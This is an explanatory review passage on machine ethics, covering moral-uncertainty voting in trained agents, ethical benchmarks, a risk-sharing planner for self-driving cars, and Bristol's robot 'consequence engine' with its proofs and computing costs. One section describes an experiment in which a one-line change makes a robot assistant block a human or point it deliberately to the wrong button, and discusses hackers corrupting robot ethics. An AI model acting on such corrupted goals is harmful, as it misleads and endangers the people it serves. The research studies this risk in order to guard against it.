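Diverting is second-best under both theories when X is above 2. When X is 5, diverting has the highest expected choiceworthiness for any credence in utilitarianism between 25 and 75 per cent. Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artefacts.

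In variance voting, the program divides each theory's scores by their typical spread across the decisions the agent faces, which removes the effect of units. This method produced the compromise when credences were similar, and it gave more weight to larger numbers of victims. But it also makes a decision depend on which other decisions are in the training world.

In the original trolley problem with X always 5, for example, the agent diverts the trolley if the utilitarian credence is above 50 per cent. If X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the threshold for saving five people rises to about 57 per cent. If the range extends to 100, the threshold is about 93 per cent, because five deaths are then minor by comparison. Adding a few large disasters to the training world would therefore make the agent less willing to prevent small ones.

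Ecoffet and Lehman found a related effect when they added a "doomsday" option, scored –300 by utilitarianism and –10 by deontology. The agent never chose it, but adding it caused the agent to do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. With X fixed at 5, the formula raises the threshold from 50 to about 89 per cent. Nash voting did not have this problem.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no voting rule can avoid every such defect. If a rule makes no random choices, never picks an option that all voters rank below another, and never lets a third option affect its choice between two others, then one voter must decide everything. These defects come from the voting rules, so more training would not remove them. Nash voting also produced ragged boundaries between choices, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to unstable training.

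### Trusting a theory less in some situations

Ecoffet and Lehman's credences stay fixed, but a utilitarian calculation should get less weight when the agent can't predict the consequences. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) propose adjusting the credences separately for each action. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and another contains an unconscious patient. The robot has time to save only one room, and it has too little computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will continue.

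The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Szabo and Modgil give the utilitarian evaluation of the left room a reliability of 0.1. Multiplying this by the credence and rescaling so that the credences add up to 1 lowers the credence in utilitarianism for that room to about 0.13. An alternative method uses the smaller of the two numbers instead of their product, which gives 0.2. The credences for the right room don't change.

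In the worked example, saving the insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while saving the patient scores 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology. The second method gives the insulin 0.2 and the patient 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. The method's adjustment doesn't change the choice here, because the unadjusted scores are 0.6 and 1.2. It would change the choice if saving the patient scored 1 under deontology. The robot would then save the insulin by 0.6 to 0.4 without the adjustment, but the patient by 0.4 to 0.2 with it.

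Szabo and Modgil ran no simulation. Their main result is a proof that methods of this kind can choose an action that every theory ranks below the alternative. In their example, one form of utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and another scores them 4 and 3. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. Weighted by these credences, the left room's total is 2.2 and the right room's is 2.61, so the robot goes right.

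They defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison is weaker than it seems, because an admission rate of zero has a definite meaning and a choiceworthiness of zero usually doesn't. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores doesn't change its one-point preference for the left room, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. With fixed credences, only the size of a theory's units matters. When credences vary by action, the choice of zero matters too, so the designers have to justify another arbitrary number.

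### Where should the numbers come from?

Designers who agree on a moral theory still have to choose numbers for its rewards. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, note that published penalties for a collision by a self-driving car range from –10 to –1,000. They propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that specialists already use, and compare this method with rewards that a programmer set by hand.

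A simulated drone had to deliver disaster aid, cross a game reserve without scaring the animals, or carry a defibrillator to a patient. For each task, Rigley and colleagues built five grid worlds and trained agents on five hand-set rewards and one modelled reward, for a total of 90 experiments. The modelled reward worked best in the game reserve, where its agent disturbed no wildlife in any of the five worlds. The agents with hand-set rewards often disturbed animals despite the penalty. In the defibrillator task, the modelled reward only equalled the best hand-set one. In the disaster task, it relieved more total damage than the average hand-set reward in four of the five worlds, but some hand-set rewards did better.

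The results clearly show that hand-set rewards are unreliable, since agents' behaviour varied widely between the programmer's five attempts at setting them. The evidence that the moral models capture ethics better is weaker. Rigley and colleagues judged the disaster and defibrillator tasks with the same formulas that supplied the modelled rewards, which gave agents trained on those rewards an advantage. The defibrillator comparison also used different discount factors, 0.9 for the modelled reward and 0.6 for the hand-set ones. A reward 20 steps away keeps about 12 per cent of its value at 0.9 and almost none at 0.6.

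The modelled disaster agent was sometimes outscored even on its own measure, and the way the researchers turned the formula into a reward may explain this. They shifted the reward below zero to stop the drone from circling over valuable cells. Each extra cell on its route then lowered its total reward or at best left it unchanged, while every cell added to the measure of total damage relieved, so an agent could follow the reward perfectly and still score badly on that measure.

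The disaster formula also contains a moral choice about how to combine predicted deaths, the predicted number of people affected and predicted damage costs. Each prediction comes from an established model, but those models don't determine how to combine the results. The formula multiplies them, so doubling the damage costs has the same effect as doubling the deaths. The cost estimate rises with a place's economic output, which can direct aid towards richer areas.

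### Same norms, different learning methods

A cleaner test of learning keeps the moral standard fixed and changes only the training method. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 98 trolley-style grid worlds for this purpose. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal square, loses 1 point per step and loses 100 if it is harmed. A separate moral score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent follows a ranked list of norms. One list puts minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots.

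The researchers compared a random agent with four others. One learned from the task reward alone, using a standard algorithm called PPO. Two methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, treated moral cost as something to keep below a limit. The last, shaped PPO, subtracted the moral cost from the reward. These are some of the average moral scores:

| Scenario and top priority | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
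|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch only; minimise harm to humans | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Push or switch; minimise harm to humans | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| Push only; avoid direct personal harm | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |

Plain PPO scored below the random agent in 12 of the 14 combinations of scenario and norms that Rosen and colleagues reported. It had learned to reach the goal, as its task required, but its reward didn't depend on what happened to the people on the track. The random agent probably scored higher because it sometimes pulled the lever by chance.

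PPO-Lagrangian did receive the moral cost, yet it scored below the random agent in 13 of the 14. Shaped PPO had the best score in all 14. Since the norms and worlds were the same for both, PPO-Lagrangian's poor results are a failure of training and are not evidence against the norms.

High scores can also be misleading, because the benchmark gives the top norm overwhelming weight. In one example, doing nothing lets five people die, pulling a switch kills three, and pushing a bystander kills one. The norm against direct personal harm has a weight of 200, and the norm of minimising deaths has a weight of 1. Pulling the switch then scores about 0.997 and doing nothing about 0.995, so an agent that lets two more people die loses only 0.002.

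## What do traffic simulations show about how cars share out risk?

In simulated traffic, cars programmed to reduce everyone's risk do less harm to pedestrians and cyclists than cars programmed to protect only their own passengers, though this adds some risk for the passengers. Much of the evidence comes from a planner developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which its designers tested in 2,000 scenarios. Most of the benefit came from the planner's utilitarian part, and the terms added for fairness made little difference.

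### From crash dilemmas to risk

In most simulated trolley problems, the agent knows exactly who will die under each option, but drivers almost never know this. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) add in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that a trolley follows a set course if nobody intervenes, whereas a self-driving car has no default course, because its software computes every path it might take.

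Ordinary driving also distributes danger. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car travelling between a truck and a cyclist. Moving closer to the truck shifts danger from the cyclist to the car's own passengers. Probably nobody gets hurt on any one trip, but over millions of trips the car's position affects who gets hurt more often. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, similarly argue for studying following distances and yielding to pedestrians, which a focus on rare dilemmas tends to obscure.

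Researchers therefore began to ask how a car should distribute risk, which they define as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause:

R = p × H

If harm runs from 0 to 1, a 1 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.5 has a risk of 0.005, and so does a 0.5 per cent chance of a collision with harm 1. An expert group advising the European Commission took the same approach in 2020, treating dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management.

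### How the Munich planner chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a program that plans the car's next two seconds and replans ten times a second. Each time, it goes through four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths, varying how far the car moves sideways and how fast it ends up going, and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user nearby.
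2. It sorts the paths into levels. The best level contains paths that are physically possible, involve no expected collision and stay below a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that has any.
4. It follows the cheapest path until the next round of planning.

A neural network predicts where each road user will be, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around the most likely position. The planner then estimates the probability of a collision by calculating how likely the car is to overlap with that road user.

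The harm estimate starts with the change in speed that a collision would force on each party. For party A, hit by party B, it is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500-kilogram car at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A second formula converts this change into harm:

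H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. A path's risk for each road user is the highest value of p × H during the two seconds.

The planner's risk cost combines four terms, where n is the number of road users:

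- Total risk, J_B = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ, is the average risk per road user. For a given set of people, minimising the average also minimises the total.
- Equality, J_E, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- Maximin, J_M = (max Hᵢ)ᵏ, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power k of at least 1.
- Responsibility, J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, where rᵢ is below 1.

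Geisslinger's thesis combines them as follows:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The total-risk term is utilitarian, except that it counts harm instead of lost welfare. The equality and maximin terms are also consequentialist, because they depend only on predicted outcomes, but they are not utilitarian. The responsibility term is not consequentialist, because the same injury counts for less if the victim broke a traffic rule. Its designers partly defend it by its consequences, arguing that it could discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop.

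The 2022 paper describes the responsibility term without the division by n. With four road users and r = 0.3, the total-risk term would then add a quarter of the responsible person's risk to the cost, and the responsibility term would subtract 0.3 of it, so putting that person in more danger would lower the cost. With the division, the person's risk still counts, at 70 per cent of its usual weight.

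The cap on risk works like a rule that excludes options before the planner scores them. If every path exceeds the cap, the car must still take one, so the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone. In one of Geisslinger's examples, a car on a busy rural road overtakes a slow scooter when there is no cap, but stays behind it when the cap is one in ten million.

### When total risk and the worst-off disagree

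Geisslinger illustrates the conflict between the terms with two people and two options, which can be treated as paths A and B. On path A, the first person has a 50 per cent chance of a collision with harm 1, and the second is safe. On path B, each person has a 50 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.6.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to first person | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Risk to second person | 0 | 0.30 |
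| Average risk | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Difference in risk | 0.50 | 0 |
| Greatest harm | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Minimising total risk favours path A, while maximin and equality favour path B. Suppose the planner uses only total risk, with weight w, and greatest harm, with weight 1 − w and k = 1. The weighted sum is then 0.25w + (1 − w) for path A and 0.30w + 0.6(1 − w) for path B. The car takes the path with the lower sum, so it takes path A only if w is above 8/9, or about 0.89.

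The planner's version of maximin uses harm and ignores probability, which can lead to strange choices. If one path led to a certain collision with harm 0.6, and another carried a 1 per cent chance of harm 1, the planner would choose the certain collision. Applying maximin to each person's risk instead would avoid this, because the highest risk would be 0.6 on the first path and 0.01 on the second.

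### Who gains and who loses

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner with no risk term. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users in the simulations follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

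In this first test, the three remaining terms had equal weights. Among the 100 highest risks under each planner, the ethical planner put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, and a similar risk on the car. The results for harm from actual collisions were less clear, and harm to other road users as a whole was about the same under both planners.

For the thesis, Geisslinger ran the scenarios again with weights from a survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin), and then with each term alone. The table gives the total estimated harm from all collisions, so a collision of the worst kind adds 1 for each person it harms. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to all other road users minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

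| Planner | The car itself | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Even the selfish planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the standard planner, because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. Replacing it with the survey-weighted planner cut that harm by a further 1.91. The same change raised harm to the car's own passengers by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles by 1.07, about twice as much. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car, which leaves out the larger increase for people in other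 vehicles.

The fairness terms contributed little at these weights. Compared with minimising total risk alone, the survey-weighted planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 but increased overall harm by 0.31. Planning for equality alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but greatly increased harm to the car. This may be partly because the equality term can fall without anyone becoming safer. For example, if a cyclist's risk is 0.5 and the car's is 0.1, raising the car's risk to 0.5 reduces the difference to zero.

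Maximin alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk altogether, and it left pedestrians and cyclists worse off than the selfish planner did. This is probably because it is designed to reduce the severity of the worst possible crash, however unlikely that crash is. The result counts against this version of maximin, but one that minimised the highest individual risk might do much better.

These differences come from few collisions. The gap in total harm between the selfish and survey-weighted planners is 0.33, a third of the harm one person would suffer in the worst kind of crash, so a handful of different scenarios could reverse it. The risk estimates are steadier because every planning step contributes to them. The car's average risk was about 3.4 in 100,000 under the survey-weighted planner and 2.3 in 100,000 under the selfish one. Passengers therefore faced about 50% more risk under the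 survey-weighted planner, though the risk was very low under both.

The cap had a larger effect on total harm than the switch from selfish to ethical planning. Adding a cap of one in 100,000 to the survey-weighted planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 and changed little about how the groups shared it. Tightening the cap to one in a million raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down or stopping can cause accidents in these scenarios, since the other vehicles never brake for the car.

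### Where the value judgements are

The harm model measures the probability of an injury at level three or above on a standard medical scale, so a crash certain to cause a serious but survivable injury gets the same score as one certain to kill. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, but scoring both in the same way treats them as equally bad.

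The model also excludes age and sex, in line with official guidance against discrimination, and gives no weight to animals or property. The car can't detect how many people are inside another vehicle, so a full minibus counts as one road user, just like a van with only a driver. The researchers did correct one bias in the crash records. Crashes on the driver's side looked worse because the driver's seat is always occupied, so they made the two sides symmetrical to avoid undervaluing front-seat passengers.

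Dividing total risk by the number of road users introduces a less visible judgement. It doesn't change how the planner ranks paths by total risk, but it does change how the planner trades risk against speed. Suppose a path gives one cyclist a risk of 0.01 and nobody else any. With two road users in the scene, the average is 0.005, and with twenty it is 0.0005. The penalty for driving slowly stays the same, so on the busier road the total-risk term gives the cyclist's safety a tenth as much weight against the car's progress. Geisslinger set the balance between risk and speed by experiment and kept it fixed, although this balance may matter more than the weights on the ethical principles.

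The survey asked people to choose nine times between options like paths A and B. Of the 247 people whose answers Geisslinger used, about 80 per cent were men, and most were young and German. They disagreed widely, and their individual weights for maximin ranged over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger acknowledges that averaging such answers produces a compromise rather than a consensus.

The survey and the planner also put the greatest harm on different scales, a problem similar to one Ecoffet and Lehman faced when they combined moral theories. The survey used probabilities such as 20 or 80 per cent and left the greatest harm unchanged. Collision probabilities on the road are usually tiny, so the planner raises the greatest harm to a power to bring it closer in size to the other terms. A weight of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in the planner as it did in the survey.

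The choice of scenarios also affects the results. Many are deliberately extreme, and the winning programs in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36 per cent of the scenarios in one phase and 50 per cent in the other. Such tests reveal differences between planners well, but rare emergencies affect the totals far more than they would in ordinary traffic.

### Newer planners

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from what the car can perceive. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this misses an important difference in what road users know. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has room, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's movements.

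They are wrong to say that the Munich planner also ignores differences in crash severity, since its harm formula gives the cyclist and the car different values. Their point about uncertainty is sound.

The researchers ran 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, with three kinds of planner. An egoistic planner minimised the car's own risk, an altruistic one minimised the risk to others, and a collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner produced the highest overall risk, because it put the car in considerable danger without making others consistently much safer. Pure altruists failed in Sugarscape for a similar reason, because they gave up a lot for small benefits to others.

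In one merging scenario, the collective planner pulled into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. They also judged the planners by the same risk formulas that the planners minimised, which gave the collective planner an advantage on collective risk. The published discount function has a positive exponent, so later risks would count for more than immediate ones, the reverse of ordinary discounting. Unless this is a misprint, it is another value judgement that a reader could easily miss.

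Li and Okhrin trained an agent on recorded traffic using the Munich approach to risk. Training rewards the agent for driving well and keeps its accumulated ethical risk below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so training replays them more often. They report that the agent had lower ethical risk than their baseline methods, with no loss of driving performance. But the agent estimated risk to pedestrians and cyclists using their actual future movements with random noise added. No real car has this information, so the results may overstate how well the agent would protect them.

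Another approach evaluates the paths a planner proposes without changing the planner itself. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives each party an adjustable weight and adds a "balance function" that discourages leaving anyone out. When applied to an overtaking manoeuvre, the framework reveals conflicts between efficiency, comfort and obeying traffic rules.

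TUM announced in *Autonomous driving* (2023) that it would test the Munich software on the street with its research vehicle, EDGAR. Geisslinger's later thesis evaluated the planner only in simulation, and the studies by Li and Okhrin and by Tolksdorf and colleagues also used simulated or recorded traffic.

### Who should set the weights?

The most direct published criticism of the Munich planner is Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The second point is true, but Geisslinger and colleagues intended this. They combined several principles because each gives unacceptable answers alone. A weighted sum settles every conflict, but only by assuming that some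 amount of one principle can always make up for a loss in another.

Somebody must then choose the rate of exchange. Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025), in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans*, argue that European Union and German rules are too vague to guide this choice. The law is written in abstract terms for human readers, but a planner needs numbers. If regulators don't supply them, manufacturers must, which leaves private companies making ethical decisions that affect public safety. Paulo and Kirchmair go further in a book on self-driving cars, arguing that the public must decide whom the cars should save, which Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, calls "a hard pill to swallow".

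Geisslinger and colleagues agree that engineers shouldn't make the final decision. They left the weights open, called for a social consensus on them and published the code, so anyone with enough computing power can change the weights and rerun the scenarios. They could also reply that no planner is neutral. The standard planner has no ethical weights, yet it caused five times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the survey-weighted one. Removing the weights from the code would only make it harder to see how the planner distributes risk.

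That reply justifies having explicit weights but doesn't give manufacturers the authority to choose them. The cap on risk may be the easiest parameter for a legislature to set. Geisslinger and colleagues compare it to a speed limit, which already balances safety against mobility. But police can measure a car's speed independently, whereas the planner compares the cap with its own estimate of risk. Geisslinger notes that his model underestimates collision probabilities because it assigns some probability to vehicles being in places where they cannot drive. If another manufacturer's model gave lower risk estimates, its cars could meet the same legal limit while driving more dangerously, so a law that set the cap would also need to regulate how cars estimate risk.

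## What goes wrong when a robot predicts consequences before acting?

A robot that predicts the results of its actions can still let people come to harm by switching between two rescues until it is too late for either. This happened in 14 of 33 trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Like the Munich planner, the Bristol robot predicts outcomes, scores them and chooses again a fraction of a second later. But its designers tested it on physical machines, whose movements never quite match the predictions.

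### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call their mechanism a consequence engine. It is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and can override its choice of action. Twice a second, it goes through these steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and everyone nearby.
2. The engine takes one possible action and simulates the next ten seconds. The robot carries out that action, and the others keep going in a straight line unless something blocks them.
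3. The engine gives each individual's simulated outcome a danger score.
4. It repeats the simulation and scoring for every other action.
5. A separate set of rules compares the scores and passes the preferred actions to the controller.

The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human who are both near a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

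| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, stopping the human from reaching the hole. Winfield and colleagues compare this with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

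Going ahead right has the lowest total danger, 8, and the lowest danger for whoever is worst off, 4, so several aggregation rules would choose it. If the collision were worse for the robot, scoring 7, the total would be 11, and a robot that minimised total danger would stand still and let the human fall. A robot that followed maximin or the published rule would still intervene. The published rule gives the human absolute priority, so it would sacrifice the robot even to spare a human a slight bump.

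The program that ran on the robots produced the same kind of priority with a weighted sum of scores for approaching the robot's goal, keeping everyone out of danger and moving towards anyone at risk. The researchers chose the weights so that serious danger to a human could rule out an action, whatever its other scores.

### Two people in danger

Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots called e-pucks and marked out a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One e-puck was the rescuer, and others stood in for humans. The stand-ins couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it, but they turned away from obstacles, so the rescuer could save one by getting in its way.

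The rescuer avoided the hole in every run when it was alone, and it saved a single "human" in every run. The researchers then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, both starting at the same distance from it. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore saved 22 of the 66 "humans". Winfield says there was clearly time to rescue one even in the runs where it saved neither.

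Winfield studied the videos and found the cause, which he calls dithering. The robot would set off towards one "human", then turn towards the other, and lose too much time to reach either. The engine chooses again every half second without considering its previous choice, so a small change in the robots' positions can reverse its decision. It also doesn't account for the time lost in each reversal, because every simulation assumes that the robot will stick with one action for ten seconds, even though the engine will make about twenty more decisions in that time.

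Frequent re-evaluation is useful because the "humans" don't travel in perfectly straight lines. Winfield and colleagues point out that predicting again from the current positions keeps correcting the engine's errors. A better engine would still update its predictions but would abandon a rescue only for a good reason.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tried a partial remedy on NAO robots, 60-centimetre humanoids. Their program imposes an action only if its score is at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which prevents switching over trivial differences. This apparently did not stop the dithering. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports that a NAO rescuer faced with two "humans" in danger changed course in three of five trials, and calls the robot "pathologically indecisive".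 A threshold doesn't help much if the scores leave out the drawbacks of switching.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write one. But the robot only needed to stick with whichever it chose, so they could have had it choose at random without taking a position on whose life comes first. Leaving out both a rule for choosing and a rule for sticking with the choice was an implicit value judgement, and it led to an outcome that no ethicist would be likely to recommend.

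Predictions about others can go wrong too. Winfield had two robots, each with its own consequence engine, approach each other head-on. Each predicted that the other would continue straight ahead. They passed smoothly in four of five runs, but in the remaining run they turned into each other's path and did the awkward dance that pedestrians sometimes do. Neither robot's model accounted for the other robot's predictions.

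### One line of code

The engine's predictions can serve any goal. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with a version of the shell game, in which a player must guess which cup hides a ball. Their version had two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. A NAO robot standing in for the human walked towards one button without knowing whether it was the right one, while a second NAO, its assistant, knew which button was right.

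About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. It predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the human would go wherever it pointed. It then scored each robot's final position by its distance in metres, d, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores more than 0.99. The researchers then changed the single line that turns the two scores into the value of an action:

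| Version | Value of an action | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Human's score | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | Assistant's own score | Goes there itself and blocks the human | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

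In Gips's weighted sum, the helpful robot is an altruist, the competitive robot is an egoist, and the aggressive robot gives the human a weight of −1, so none of them is a utilitarian.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the danger of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, settings that users can adjust and, above all, hackers. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) adds that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use.

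The experiment shows that the change is easy to make, which the researchers call "hardly surprising". It doesn't show that robots without explicit ethics are safer, since an attacker could also change an ordinary robot's goals. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that explicit ethics makes the attack easier by concentrating a robot's behaviour in a few rules. That is plausible, but having only a few rules also makes them easier to inspect.

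Some of the ethics also lies outside that line. If someone gave the helpful assistant false information about which button was right, it would lead the human to the wrong one without any change to its scoring. The robot's model of the human also affects what it does. In some of the rescue experiments that Winfield describes, the robot calls out "danger!" to a "human" approaching a hazard. If the answer is "ok, understood", the robot reclassifies the human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and doesn't intervene. Changing this one label lets an informed person take a risk.

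A simulator gives little help in deciding when to respect such a choice. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that simulation can predict risks to safety but is not an effective way to establish risks to people's free will. For a home-support robot whose owner smokes, they suggest that the robot check that the owner knows the dangers and then not interfere.

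### Proving what the engine will choose

Even after 30 successful rescues in a row, the failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. They rebuilt the consequence engine as a filter that keeps the actions least harmful to humans and then, among those, the ones least harmful to the robot.

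They first placed this engine in a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human, but it did prove that a human never fell if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to them.

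A further analysis found that the first human never fell into the hole, while the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that a random choice among equidistant squares would have changed the result. A detail of route planning that nobody had chosen on moral grounds therefore determined which human was in danger.

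The researchers also checked the engine without any particular world. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. In all 65,536 cases, the engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action did too. They also proved that the robot must fall into the hole if the only alternative is to bump into a human. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't yet express exceptions to this strict priority.

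These proofs are stronger than any number of trials, but they cover only the step from predictions to choice. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an action is safe, the engine can choose it, kill someone and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem about single choices also would not reveal dithering, where a robot keeps turning between two people in equal danger, because the robot never picks a worse action at any given moment. A property that covers the whole episode, like the one about safe paths, could reveal it. But in the grid the robot reaches any square in one step, so switching between people wastes no time.

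A proof also cannot show that the priorities are right. To check them, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) points to an "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and colleagues advocate, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

### How much computing does it take?

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that consequentialist ethics is easier to build into a robot than ethics based on duties or virtues, because a simulator can estimate consequences. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines the separate question of whether the robot can calculate them in time.

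Stenseke begins with an imaginary oracle that gives the value of any action's outcome in one step. The program can then find the best action by checking each action once and storing the best so far, so twice as many actions take twice as long.

The trouble starts when an agent can combine actions. Either of two drugs may help a patient while both together kill, so the program must evaluate the combination separately. Order can matter too, since switching off a machine before reaching into it is safer than doing so afterwards. If each action can occur at most once, the number of possible plans grows very quickly:

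| Available actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

The Bristol engine tests about 60 actions a second. At that speed, testing every ordered plan for ten actions would take nearly two days, even if a whole plan took no longer to simulate than a single action. The engine actually has 30 actions, and testing just the 900 plans of one or two steps would take 15 seconds, longer than the ten seconds the robot looks ahead. Simulating every sequence of choices to prevent dithering would therefore take a lot of computation, whereas a rule for sticking to a rescue would need almost none.

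Real robots also have no oracle, so they must work out the probabilities of outcomes themselves. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of events with links showing which depend on which. A long chain of causes can still be easy to compute. If each of 30 yes-or-no events depends only on the one before, the calculation takes roughly 120 steps. But if the events depend on one another in more complicated ways, the program may have to consider a number of combinations closer to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

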